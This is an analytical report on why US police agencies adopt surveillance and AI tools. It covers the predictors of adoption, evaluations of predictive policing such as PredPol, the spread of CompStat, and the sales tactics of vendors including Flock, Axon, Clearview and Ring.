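Lack of money may keep some departments from adopting surveillance tools. Among departments without surveillance cameras, 68.4 percent told Oliver and Kugler that the cameras were too expensive, and 55.6 percent of those without facial recognition said the same about it. Even in places with more than 10,000 people, only 23.1 percent of departments said they had enough funding for the technology they needed, compared with 14.7 percent in the smallest places. But a 2018 study by Nowacki and Willits, cited by Nix and colleagues, found that agencies with larger budgets were less likely to have body-worn cameras. Nowacki and Willits thought the reason might be the high cost of testing and running the cameras in a large agency, since every officer who wears one adds footage to store and review.

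Staff may matter as much as money, because someone has to write the grant application, compare products, connect the new system to the old ones and train the officers. In a department with eight officers, the person doing this work probably also patrols. Nearly half of the departments in the largest places had a technology officer, compared with only a fifth of those in the smallest. Large departments have also usually adopted other technology before, which may make the next purchase less daunting. They can pay chiefs more, so they may attract ones known for introducing new things.

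Vendor attention is a third possibility. About half of the departments without facial recognition had never seriously considered it, and 12.7 percent weren't sure how to get it, as one would expect if nobody had tried to sell it to them. Salespeople have good reason to visit a department with 300 officers before one with eight, because the visits take about as long and the larger department's contract would be much bigger. Oliver and Kugler didn't ask about sales contact, so this is a guess. Departments may also have ignored facial recognition because they had few cases that called for it.

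Larger agencies may be more likely to adopt a tool partly because they have more officers who could propose it. Most surveys count an agency as a user whether it has one plate reader or a hundred. Suppose each group of ten officers has a 5 percent chance per year of persuading the chief to try a new tool. An agency with ten officers then has a 5 percent chance of adopting that year. An agency with 200 officers has twenty such groups, so its chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, even if its officers are no richer, better trained or more eager.

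Larger agencies also tend to serve more urban places with lower shares of white residents. About two-thirds of the smallest places in Oliver and Kugler's survey were in the most rural category, compared with 4.5 percent of the largest. Half of the smallest were in the category with the highest share of white residents, compared with about a fifth of the largest. When they sorted departments by urbanization or race instead of population, they got very similar patterns, so they couldn't tell from simple percentages which of the three traits mattered.

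In a one-time survey, an agency that adopted a tool and later dropped it can also look like one that never adopted it. Strom's review describes an analysis of LEMAS data in which 48 percent of smaller agencies stopped using crime-mapping software within two years, compared with 2.7 percent of larger ones. If 30 percent of small agencies and 30 percent of large ones had adopted the software on the same day, about 16 percent of the small agencies and 29 percent of the large ones would still be using it two years later. A survey at that point would make large agencies look almost twice as likely to adopt, even though both groups had adopted at the same rate.

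To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to include each agency's budget, number of technology staff, dates of sales contacts and number of officers in one equation. In *The Adoption of Robotics by Government Agencies*, Whitford, Yates and colleagues (2019) found that budget, workload, surroundings and professionalism were among the traits that predicted whether American crime laboratories adopted robotics.

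### Region and population

Nix and colleagues split their 665 departments into four size groups and looked for predictors of body-worn cameras within each, so that differences between large and small departments wouldn't explain the results. Region was the most consistent predictor. In all four groups, southern departments were more likely than northeastern ones to have cameras. Western departments were also more likely than northeastern ones to have them in the two groups with the most officers.

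Unions are one possible reason, since they are more common among police in the Northeast. Nowacki and Willits found that departments with collective bargaining were less likely to use the cameras, and in Boston the police union went to court to stop the department from requiring them. But Nix and colleagues had no data on unions in their sample. Crime mapping followed a similar regional pattern, spreading faster in the Pacific, Mountain and South Atlantic states than in New England, according to a study in Strom's review. These findings don't establish whether plate readers or facial recognition follow the same pattern, and unions may care less about tools used to watch the public than about cameras that also record officers.

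The results for race are weaker. In the three groups of departments with 25 or more officers, doubling the Black share of a city's population was associated with roughly 35 to 45 percent higher odds of having body-worn cameras. In the smallest departments, it was associated with about 30 percent lower odds. Nix and colleagues suggest that small departments in cities with larger Black populations may lack the money, while large ones face more public pressure over the use of force.

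These results warrant caution because each estimate rests on only 113 to 157 departments, and Nix and colleagues counted results as significant if chance alone would produce them less than 10 percent of the time, rather than the usual 5 percent. When they left out South Carolina, which had passed a law requiring the cameras where outside money was available, the result for departments with 50 to 99 officers no longer met even the 10 percent standard.

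Nix and colleagues also reported no relationship between body-worn camera use and a city's violent crime rate, the rate of police shootings in its state, its Hispanic population, its county's vote for Donald Trump, or how much support the chief felt from the mayor, council, courts and prosecutors. With samples this small, a modest effect could easily go undetected. Agencies usually cite crime as their reason for wanting surveillance technology, but body-worn cameras are a poor test of that reason because departments often adopt them to settle disputes about officers' conduct. A study of plate readers and car theft would be a better test.

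### Stakeholders, strategy and leadership

Schuck (2017), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Surveillance Cameras in Law Enforcement*, used data from more than 2,500 agencies to study cameras in patrol cars and on mobile devices. Stakeholders inside and outside the agency influenced adoption more than any other trait she tested, and cameras were most common in poor communities. She also found that some agencies were dropping cameras while others were adding them. Nix and colleagues found no link between adoption and officials' support, but the two results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things. A chief can feel that the mayor is generally supportive even if the mayor has never asked for cameras. Among Oliver and Kugler's respondents, only about 16 percent of the departments without facial recognition cited a lack of political support, and about 20 percent cited privacy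 concerns. No department said that the technology was unreliable.

Police agencies mostly don't choose tools to fit their approach to policing, according to Strom, who led a study funded by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Department of Justice. RTI International, a research institute, and the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders, surveyed more than 1,200 agencies and analyzed the answers of 749. Haskins and Chapman (2018), in *Harmonizing Police Technology Acquisitions with Policing Strategy*, date the data to September 2014. Ninety-six percent of the agencies had at least one of 18 technologies, ranging from car cameras to plate readers. But nationally, the strategies an agency emphasized had little relationship to how many of the technologies it used. Strom concluded that agencies usually buy technology ad hoc, in response to executives'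 decisions, perceived needs, community demands and available funding.

There were exceptions. Agencies that emphasized zero-tolerance policing, which means strict enforcement against minor offenses, used less technology, and agencies that emphasized predictive policing were more likely to have plate readers. Strategy mattered more among the 302 agencies with 250 or more officers. In that group, agencies that emphasized community policing or hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers in small areas with a lot of crime, used more technology and were more likely to have plate readers. Even there, the technology may have come before the strategy. A department that acquires mapping software can see its hot spots for the first time, and may then start to describe hot-spot policing as its strategy. The survey also asked agencies what they planned to buy, which is more useful for forecasting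 than for explaining what they already had.

The newest evidence on leadership comes from an online survey of Texas police chiefs about generative AI, which writes text and makes images. Among the 140 who responded, chiefs with a transformational leadership style, meaning they motivate staff with a vision of change, were more likely to be using generative AI or planning to. So were chiefs with advanced degrees and those with larger budgets. Neither having deployed body-worn cameras nor having a formal AI policy made a difference. By contrast, Nowacki and Willits found that agencies already using more technology were more likely to have body-worn cameras. Experience with hardware may not carry over to chatbots, which anyone can open in a browser.

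These results come from one state and one technology, and they count agencies that were only planning to use it. The chiefs also reported both leadership and use themselves, so a chief who wants to seem modern could exaggerate both. Facial recognition and plate readers cost more than a chatbot subscription and attract more opposition, so a chief's personality might matter less for them, or a chief's ability to persuade a council might matter more.

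The table sorts the findings by trait. It includes evidence on body-worn cameras, crime mapping and generative AI because few researchers have tested traits other than size for plate readers, facial recognition or predictive policing.

| Trait | What researchers found | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger agencies have more plate readers, drones, gunshot detection and predictive policing. The pattern for body-worn cameras changed over time. | Recurs in Brooks, Oliver and Kugler and Strom |
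| Budget | Larger budgets went with generative AI in Texas but with fewer body-worn cameras in Nowacki and Willits. Departments often cite cost. | Mixed |
| Leadership | Transformational leadership and advanced degrees went with generative AI. | One study, in one state |
| Region | Body-worn cameras were more common in the South than in the Northeast. Crime mapping spread slowly in New England. | Recurs for two tools, neither of them AI surveillance |
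| Population makeup | Whiter places had less of every tool in Oliver and Kugler. A larger Black population went with body-worn cameras in larger departments and against them in the smallest. | Recurs in part, but hard to separate from size |
| Crime | Nix and colleagues reported no link between violent crime and body-worn cameras. | One study of one tool |
| Outside stakeholders | They were among the strongest influences in Schuck. Officials' general support showed no link in Nix and colleagues. | One study in favor, one against, with different measures |
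| Unions | Agencies with collective bargaining had fewer body-worn cameras. | One study |
| Policing strategy | There was little relationship nationally and a stronger one in large agencies. | One study |
| Earlier technology | It predicted body-worn cameras but not generative AI. | Mixed |

### Adoption and its effects

These predictors also matter for measuring the tools' effects. Han and Oh (2025), in *AI Adoption in U.S. Police Departments*, followed 3,270 municipal departments from 2016 to 2022 and separated analytical tools, such as predictive policing, from surveillance tools, such as facial recognition and plate readers. They estimate that adopting analytical tools reduced total arrests by 9.1 percent and Black people's share of arrests by 3.1 percent, without reducing the share of crimes solved. Surveillance tools increased racial disparities by 7.6 percent in departments where more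 than 83 percent of officers were white, but not in more diverse ones.

Han and Oh compared each department with itself over time, which rules out fixed traits, such as region, as explanations for their results, but not traits that change along with adoption. For example, a new chief who buys predictive software may also tell officers to make fewer arrests for minor offenses, and arrests would then fall with or without the software. The Texas results support this concern because they tie adoption to the person in charge. Because Han and Oh's data follow the same departments for seven years, a researcher could also use them to estimate which traits in one year predict adoption in the next, as Berry and Berry did for lotteries.

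## Do agencies learn from results or copy one another?

Predictive policing is the best available test of this question. It spread among American agencies within about a decade, researchers evaluated it several times, and most of the original products have since disappeared. If agencies learn from results, they should adopt tools that have been shown to work, whereas if they copy one another, they should adopt what prominent departments use. Many agencies adopted predictive policing before anyone had published a randomized trial of it, which counts against learning, at least about crime reduction. When agencies later dropped the software, they mostly cited their own experience.

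### From a federal symposium to a product

The term "predictive policing" caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. In 2009, the National Institute of Justice gave planning grants to seven agencies: the police departments of Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Washington and Shreveport, Louisiana, and the Maryland State Police. That November, the institute brought police leaders and researchers to Los Angeles for the first Predictive Policing Symposium. The Los Angeles police hosted and gave tours of their new headquarters and crime center.

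The National Institute of Justice's *Predictive Policing Symposiums* records the results participants heard, the most striking of which came from Richmond, Virginia. Police there had found that New Year's Eve gunfire was limited to a few areas and a two-hour period. They concentrated officers in those areas during those hours, and random gunfire fell 47 percent, weapons seizures rose 246 percent, and the department saved $15,000 by deploying 50 fewer officers. But weather or chance could explain much of a result from one holiday in one city.

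Not every chief was convinced by predictive policing. Tom Casady of Lincoln, Nebraska, asked whether it was new or just a combination of existing ideas, and days later his blog post *Predictive policing* (Casady, 2009) described it as "being touted as the next big thing." Jim Bueermann, the chief in Redlands, California, said the participants would have to convince their mayors and council members that it was different. Supporters still had to argue for the practice, so it had not yet reached the point that Gilardi treats as a sign of emulation, when opponents have to argue against it.

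At a second symposium, in June 2010, smaller departments worried about the cost, the complicated software and how to keep a program going after the first grant ran out. Participants asked for more research on what worked and for success stories to win over officers and leaders, though success stories alone can't show how often a tool fails.

Los Angeles began using two systems in 2011. One was PredPol, a commercial product that used ten years of records on the type, place and time of crimes to mark boxes about 500 feet on a side where crime was most likely in the next 12 hours. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had no calls to answer. At a 2024 workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson described an early tool of this kind that borrowed from earthquake research. According to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the tool assumed that some property crimes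 have "aftershocks" nearby, either because the same people return or because the place remains an easy target.

The other system, Operation LASER, grew out of a federally funded project. It directed patrols to zones that officers had chosen, and it ranked people by points. A person received five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a prior arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on record, plus one point for each recent "quality" contact with police. Each area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points. According to *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* (Thomas, 2024), Chicago started its own list of people at risk of committing or suffering violence in 2012, and it eventually included more than 400,000 people.

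By around 2014, more than a quarter of large agencies reported using predictive software. Sales efforts drove some of this spread. Reporters later found PredPol forecasts for 38 jurisdictions on an unsecured server.

### What the evaluations found

The first published randomized trial of predictive policing took place in Shreveport in 2012. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) reports that researchers paired police districts with similar crime trends and randomly chose one of each pair to use predictive policing. The three treatment districts received maps divided into squares 400 feet wide. A statistical model estimated each square's chance of at least one property crime in the next month, using past crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season. The maps showed squares with a 40 to 60 percent chance in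 orange and those above 60 percent in red. The three control districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols.

Property crime did not fall significantly more in the treatment districts than in the control districts. Two treatment districts under one command had 35 percent less crime than their controls during the first four months, but the gain did not last, and the monthly hours that officers put into the program fell by more than 60 percent over the trial. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also compared forecasts with ordinary crime maps, so it shows only that the forecasts didn't clearly beat the maps. The treatment districts spent 6 to 10 percent less, which might interest a chief more than the crime figures.

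A 2015 trial in three police areas in Los Angeles and two districts in Kent, England, had more favorable results. It compared the places PredPol chose for patrols with those chosen by crime analysts. Crime was almost twice as likely in the places the algorithm chose, and patrols there reduced expected crime by 7.4 percent, twice the reduction from patrols in the places analysts chose. Founders of PredPol helped write the study, which gave other chiefs a reason to want an independent test.

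*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot of Chicago's list of people considered at high risk of gun violence. It found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on it. The city kept the list until 2019.

Los Angeles had no independent review of its own programs until March 2019, when the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General published its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*. Officers had spent 28,264 hours in PredPol boxes in 2018, 41 percent more than the year before, while vehicle crime, the only kind PredPol was forecasting there, fell 3 percent. But the department's two records of those hours disagreed. One showed 3,877 hours for the Devonshire area and 9 for Harbor, while the other showed 901 and 373.

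The inspector general also looked at 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019. About 74 percent lasted less than a minute, probably because officers were driving through. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police facility. Similarly, about half the hours recorded in LASER zones came from cars that were not in service, many of them parked at police buildings. Violent crime fell 5 percent in the LASER zones and 4 percent outside them. The inspector general concluded that the data were too unreliable to show whether either program reduced crime. After eight years, the department did not appear to compile regular reports on the programs.

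The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) tests PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000. It compares 23,760 predictions from February to December 2018 with the city's crime reports. The company, by then named Geolitica, argued that a patrol could prevent a forecast crime, so the reporters removed the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the predicted area, leaving 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if police received a report of the right type of crime in that area during the shift, and they enlarged the areas slightly to be generous.

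Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or less than half a percent, were correct. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 predictions (0.6 percent) were correct. For burglary, about 0.1 percent were.

Those rates make the software look worse than it was, because it made 80 predictions a day in a city that averaged about one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 such crimes in the whole period had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4 percent. A better measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent. The Markup judged that only slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

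The fullest and latest summary, *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee and colleagues, 2024), found 161 studies from 2007 to 2022, of which only six tested forecasts in the field. Five of the six reported some benefit. The other 155 used past data, mostly to show that a model could have predicted crimes that had already happened. Of the 134 that tested a specific model, 130 reported favorable results. Lee and colleagues think this partly reflects journals' preference for positive findings.

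The six field studies are weak support for the software that agencies bought. Lee and colleagues left out models that used only police crime data, so the six don't include the PredPol trial. One of the six targeted traffic crashes in Nashville, and another used hospital records in Cardiff. In the closest match to the purchased software, an experiment in Philadelphia, marked patrol cars in predicted areas reduced property crime by 31 percent. But Jerry Ratcliffe, who led the experiment, told the 2024 workshop that the reduction amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled areas.

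### Adoption beside evidence

| Year | Adoption and dropping | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | Seven agencies receive planning grants. Los Angeles starts PredPol and LASER. | Anecdotes, and no randomized trial |
| 2012–2013 | Chicago creates its list and tests it. | None from the Shreveport trial yet |
| 2014 | About 28 percent of large agencies report using predictive software. | Shreveport: no significant effect |
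| 2015 | LASER starts to expand across Los Angeles. | PredPol trial: 7.4 percent less crime |
| 2016 | Chicago keeps its list. | Chicago: no protection for people on the list |
| 2019 | Chicago drops its list, and Los Angeles drops LASER. | Los Angeles: no conclusion possible |
| 2020 | Los Angeles drops PredPol. | |
| 2023 | Geolitica announces no shutdown publicly, but *Wired* reports one. | Plainfield: less than half a percent of predictions correct |
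| 2024 | | Review: six field studies out of 161 |

No trials had been published, so the early adopters could have learned only from informal reports. Los Angeles was the department best placed to provide them, but it had no reliable records of its own. In *Predictive Policing*, Meijer and Wessels (2019) reviewed the research and concluded that convincing arguments and anecdotes, rather than systematic evidence, were driving the trend toward predictive policing.

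Adoption after 2015 is harder to interpret because a chief who read both the Shreveport and PredPol trials could reasonably have decided for or against it. As late as 2019, Weisburd and Braga wrote in *Predictive Policing* that the approach was beginning to show "modest positive results." Chicago most clearly failed to respond to evidence, keeping its list for three years after the evaluation, though the city may have been waiting for a better version because the evaluation covered an early pilot.

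The case for emulation is circumstantial. Federal officials gave most of their first grants to some of the country's best-known departments, and Los Angeles served as both host and example. But the participants also shared a problem, shrinking budgets, that could have led them to the same software without any copying. Chief George Gascón of San Francisco told the 2009 symposium that tighter budgets meant police had to do more with less. A researcher who knew the year each agency signed up could tell emulation from learning. If agencies were emulating Los Angeles, adoption should jump among those that look up to it soon after it adopted, whereas if they were learning from results, the jump should come after the 2015 trial.

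### Did chiefs learn about something other than crime?

Chiefs may still have learned from results if the results they cared about were price, officers' workload or public reaction rather than crime statistics.

Price is the best-supported explanation. *The Markup's* companion article, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), reports that Plainfield's contract set a fee of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. At that price, a chief could reasonably try the software before anyone had proved that it worked. As of the 2019 review, Los Angeles had PredPol for free. Chief Michel Moore ended its use in April 2020, blaming the city's finances during the pandemic and not activists' objections, according to BuzzFeed News. The evidence on crime had barely changed since the review, but The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of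 racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore on projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup that his department dropped its crime prediction software because it had rarely, if ever, used it. In Elgin, Illinois, officers thought the software's predictions resembled what they already knew from experience. When the department raised their concerns, the company warned that the software might not be very effective in communities with little crime.

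Public reaction probably contributed in Los Angeles, despite Moore's explanation. The inspector general's review began after a public meeting in July 2018 at which civil liberties groups criticized the programs. The department then stopped adding data to its list of chronic offenders. When it ended that program, Moore told commissioners that the department would not use programs that fail to produce results, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End Controversial Data Collection Program*. His statement suggests that the department learned from results, but it kept PredPol for another year, even though the inspector general had found PredPol's results just as hard to judge. Some other cities banned the software by law.

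This reply explains why agencies dropped predictive policing better than why they adopted it. It also describes a different process from diffusion, since Plainfield, Elgin and Los Angeles all gave reasons from their own departments and none cited another agency's experience. Plainfield's contract had run out by about January 2019, more than a year before Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, so it wasn't following Los Angeles's example.

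An agency's own trial can show whether officers use a tool, but rarely whether it reduces crime. If PredPol had cut Plainfield's relevant crimes by 7.4 percent, as in the 2015 trial, the city would have had 25 fewer crimes over about ten months. But two periods of that length, with about 336 crimes each, would typically differ by about 26 through chance alone. Even a careful chief would have had trouble detecting the benefit without combining data from many cities.

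Unreliable information also passed between agencies. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and loved the results. Guarino, from the same department, said Plainfield police never used the system to direct patrols. If Guarino is right, a chief elsewhere who relied on the quote would have been trying to learn from results that didn't exist.

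Before it closed at the end of 2023, Geolitica was already selling some departments cheaper versions of its software without daily predictions. SoundThinking hired its engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime prediction code. At the 2024 workshop, several speakers noted that people no longer use the term "predictive policing" much, and Bueermann, by then at a policing think tank, expected similar forecasting to become part of larger software packages. Agencies that get forecasting this way may never make a separate decision about it, so an evaluation would be less likely to influence them.

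### CompStat and other police innovations

CompStat began in New York in 1994, when Bratton ran the city's police. At regular meetings, senior officers question local commanders about the latest crime statistics in their areas and how they plan to respond. CompStat is a management method that any agency with crime records can copy without buying much.

In the federally funded study *Police Departments' Adoption of Innovative Practices*, Mastrofski and Fridell compared its spread with that of nine other innovations. In late 2013, they asked 76 agencies which innovations they had adopted and what year each became formal policy. They measured speed as the time it took for the share of agencies with a formal policy on an innovation to rise from 10 to 50 percent.

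| Innovation | What it involves | From 10 to 50 percent | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community policing | Working with residents on local problems | 1990–1995 | 5 |
| Early intervention | Flagging officers who may have conduct problems | 1998–2006 | 8 |
| CompStat | Reviewing crime statistics with commanders | 1999–2008 | 9 |
| Broken windows | Acting on minor disorder to prevent serious crime | 1990–2000 | 10 |
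| Video recording | Recording officers at work | 2000–2010 | 10 |
| Hot spots policing | Concentrating officers where crime is high | 1994–2006 | 12 |
| Problem-oriented policing | Finding and fixing the causes of repeated problems | 1991–2004 | 13 |
| Procedural justice | Treating people fairly and explaining decisions | 1980–2000 | 20 |
| Crime analysis | Studying crime data systematically | 1983–2003 | 20 |

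The tenth, evidence-based policing, means choosing practices according to research on their effects. It was the least adopted of the ten, and 42 percent of the agencies had a policy on it by 2013.

How fast these practices spread did not match the strength of the evidence for them. Hot spots policing has some of the best experimental support in policing, yet it took longer to spread than CompStat and more than twice as long as community policing. Mastrofski and Fridell attribute the speed of community policing largely to generous federal grants and that of CompStat partly to publicity about New York. They suggest software vendors may have sped the spread of early intervention systems. These explanations are untested, but if they are right, community policing spread through resource sharing, early intervention systems through vendor influence, and CompStat probably through emulation.

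The spread of CompStat is hard to classify as learning or copying because New York was both successful and prestigious. Crime there fell steeply in the 1990s, so a chief who copied its CompStat meetings could have been responding to its results or its reputation. Crime also fell in many cities without CompStat, so a chief who weighed the evidence carefully should have doubted how much credit the meetings deserved.

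Shipan and Volden found that imitation fades faster than learning, so the timing of adoption can also help distinguish them. CompStat reached half of the agencies in 2008, but by 2013 the share with a formal policy had risen only to 53 percent, with another 20 percent using it informally. Imitation would produce this quick rise and stall, but the stall could also mean that most agencies large enough to need CompStat meetings already had them.

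Nearly three-quarters of the agencies had adopted at least eight of the ten innovations. Agencies that chose according to evidence should have been more selective, since the evidence for the ten varied so much. But an agency can easily adopt an innovation in name only, and the survey didn't measure how fully agencies put each one into practice. Half of the responding agencies had more than 255 officers, so the findings may not apply to small departments. Respondents also had to report dates from up to thirty years earlier.

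Practices that don't involve buying a product can also cluster among neighboring agencies. A 2022 study in the sociology journal *Socius* examined such clustering in arrests for low-level offenses. Salespeople, who might explain clustering in camera adoption, can't explain it for arrests. Shared state laws and courts could, as could officers who move between neighboring agencies.

### Plate readers and facial recognition

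Research on the effects of these tools doesn't seem to have influenced their adoption much so far. Lum and colleagues gave likely reasons for the rapid spread of plate readers, and studies of their effect on crime weren't among them. Los Angeles police already had plate readers in 2018, before the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General set out to measure their effect on recoveries of stolen cars, arrests and crime.

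However, agencies may learn from results more easily with plate readers than with predictive policing. An officer who stops a stolen car after an alert knows the reader worked and can tell a colleague in the next town. Such stories are evidence that the cameras find stolen cars, but they don't show whether car theft falls, how many alerts are wrong, or whether officers would have found the cars anyway.

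Most of the relevant research on facial recognition tests its accuracy, which improved enormously between 2017 and 2024. If chiefs had been following those tests, some who lacked the software in 2020 should have cited errors as a reason, but none did in Oliver and Kugler's survey. That question covered only reasons for not having the software, so the answers can't show whether later gains in accuracy persuaded anyone to adopt it.

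## How much do vendors drive adoption?

Vendors have probably brought surveillance tools to small agencies sooner than those agencies would have found them, and vendors have a lot of control over which product an agency uses and on what terms. But nobody has shown how many agencies would have gone without a tool if no company had tried to sell them one. Most of the evidence describes how vendors sell, and little of it covers agencies that decided not to buy.

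Three companies matter most in the 2026 market. Axon, formerly called Taser, makes stun guns and body-worn cameras. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, is the most prominent seller of license plate readers. *Flock tightens guardrails* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the company had more than 120,000 cameras in the United States and a valuation of $8.4 billion by August. Motorola Solutions sells plate readers, body-worn cameras and dispatch software. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026), a white paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes all three as trying to become the main platform on which a police department runs.

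### How sellers lower the barriers

A free trial removes the price and often avoids review by anyone outside the police department, a concern EFF raises in *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes at a High and Dangerous Cost*. Clearview AI, whose facial recognition software searches photos copied from the web, offered trials directly to individual officers. In 2021, BuzzFeed News published a list of 1,803 public agencies whose employees had tried or used the software by February 2020. Reporters contacted all of the agencies; 335 confirmed it, 210 denied it, and the rest declined to comment or didn't answer. Sign-ups without the department's permission don't count as adoption, but an officer who had identified a suspect during a trial could ask the chief to pay for the software.

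Flock has used a similar approach with access to its shared database. Feet in 2 Worlds, a news organization, obtained an August 2025 email in which a Flock sales manager told Portland, Oregon, that the usual offer was 90 days of nationwide access followed by free local access indefinitely. The manager was willing to extend the nationwide access for Portland and asked for a meeting about putting cameras in the city.

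Giving away equipment works best when the agency will need a paid service to keep using it. When Taser renamed itself Axon in April 2017, it offered every American police officer a free body-worn camera for a year, with software and video storage. A department that accepted would have ended the year with footage in Axon's system, some of it evidence it had to keep. It could then pay for a subscription or move the footage and retrain its officers. The offer can't explain most of the spread of body-worn cameras, though, since nearly half of agencies already had them in 2016.

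Bundling reduces the number of decisions a city council makes. *Reno's $21.8M Axon Deal* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against plate-reader cameras, reports that Reno's police asked their city council in October 2026 to approve a multi-year Axon contract for plate readers, drones and AI software. A council that might have debated each tool votes once on all of them, and rejecting one means reopening the whole deal. EFF adds that existing customers are more likely to get free trials of a company's other products, and that integrated features make it harder for them to leave.

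Vendors can also use the connections between products to push agencies toward one seller. Flock Safety told customers in *Axon plans to sever APIs with Flock* that Axon would stop supporting the data link between the two companies' systems for new shared customers from July 24, 2025. That would have given a department with Axon body-worn cameras a reason to prefer Axon's plate readers, even if Flock's were better or cheaper.

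Vendors' help with grant applications saves staff time, which small departments lack as much as money. EFF's *Selling Safety* (2026) cites pages offering grant help for Flock and Motorola products and a session at Axon's 2023 conference on winning federal funds for de-escalation tools. The government pays in these cases, but the seller has found the money and knows which of its products fit the grant rules.

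Vendors can help police counter political opposition with scripted publicity. 404 Media's *Own the Narrative* describes a leaked guide in which Flock coaches police on presenting its cameras to city councils. Flock advises them to brief city managers and council members before any public meeting, prepare a script, and shift discussion of the price toward "the cost of unresolved crime." One of Flock's success stories is Richmond, California, where the cameras were off while officials examined who could search the data. Police presented two and a half years of local results, including 274 arrests and 259 recovered vehicles, and the council voted 4–3 to bring the cameras back.

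That vote was close enough that the presentation could have mattered, but the police already wanted the cameras, and Flock chose the example. Companies also spend money on state politics. The Intercept (2026) found that Motorola Solutions had donated more than $986,000 to political groups since the start of 2023, and that Axon had given $225,000 to groups of Democratic and Republican attorneys general.

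Conferences let a company reach hundreds of chiefs at once, and let chiefs compare products without arranging a visit from each seller. *COMPUTER COPS*, a July 2026 investigation by The Verge of AI sales to police, centers on the International Association of Chiefs of Police technology conference in Fort Worth, Texas. Thousands attended, but the organizers barred the press, so the reporter interviewed attendees nearby. Much of the AI on offer was meant to automate routine work, such as steps that later feed into court cases, rather than to watch people. But a company that sells a department a report-writing tool may later offer it surveillance tools.

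Cloud companies also promote other vendors' products. *Inside Amazon's Aggressive Push to Get Cops Using AI Surveillance* (Forbes, 2025), which draws on emails obtained through public records requests, describes Amazon pitching its partners' products to police, including tools for gun detection, report writing and tracking people through video. Amazon rents out the servers, so it can profit whichever partner wins the sale.

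Vendors can bypass police budgets by selling to homeowners' associations and shops. Flock sold to private communities first, and *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) describes both police departments and private communities installing its cameras. If a neighborhood shares its cameras with the police, the department gets searchable data without a council vote, and a later purchase of its own cameras looks like an addition to something it already uses. Police surveys that cover only equipment will miss this earlier access.

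### Ring

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, sells doorbell cameras to households and used police departments mostly as a way to reach those customers. The company began courting police as early as 2016, according to WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes*. It threw parties with free food and open bars, and it gave officers discount codes and fliers in return for promoting its products.

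The partnerships gave police access to a portal linked to Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing videos and crime reports. A department could join without spending anything, though terms varied. Motherboard, a technology news site, obtained a 2019 agreement with Lakeland, Florida, under which the police received 15 free cameras and agreed to encourage residents to adopt the app. The department also earned $10 in credit toward more cameras for each resident who downloaded it because of the partnership.

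Ring also set the rules for asking residents for video. *Amazon's Ring Partners With 400 Police Forces* (Kelleher, 2019) reports that police had to cite a relevant case and limit the request to a certain time and area, and that residents could decline or opt out of future requests. Police needed no warrant because residents were sharing voluntarily. However, Ring admitted to handing over footage without the owner's permission in 11 emergencies in the first half of 2022.

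Motherboard counted about 200 police agencies partnered with Ring in July 2019, and on August 28 Ring announced 405. Some of the apparent doubling was probably better counting, since the first figure came from reporters and the second from the company, but the activation dates on Ring's map showed that many agencies had joined recently. By October 2023, the number was over 2,600, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments*.

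Ring's police program grew quickly but reached only about 15 percent of American police agencies. Between August 2019 and October 2023, roughly 3 percent of the remaining agencies joined each year. If free access and heavy promotion were enough to drive adoption, the rate should have been higher. Some agencies that didn't join, such as campus forces and constables, had little use for doorbell video, and Ring may never have contacted others.

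Ring's police partnerships also bear on why large agencies adopt first. Oliver and Kugler's survey found that partnerships were more common in larger places, and price can't explain that because the portal was free. Larger places have more Ring owners, which makes a partnership more useful to both the police and Ring, so both had a reason to start there.

An agency that has signed up may not consider itself an adopter. Los Angeles police received 202,552 emails from Neighbors between July 2020 and September 2022, and they gave Ring the zip codes it used to set up alert zones, but a police spokesperson told The Markup, "We do not 'work with' RING." Many of the emails were copies of the same alert to different officers, and over 30 percent of a sample of 1,000 distinct alerts described no crime. The number of partner agencies is therefore a poor measure of how much police used the service.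 Still, departments across the country made more than 20,000 requests for home security footage in 2020, so many of them did use it.

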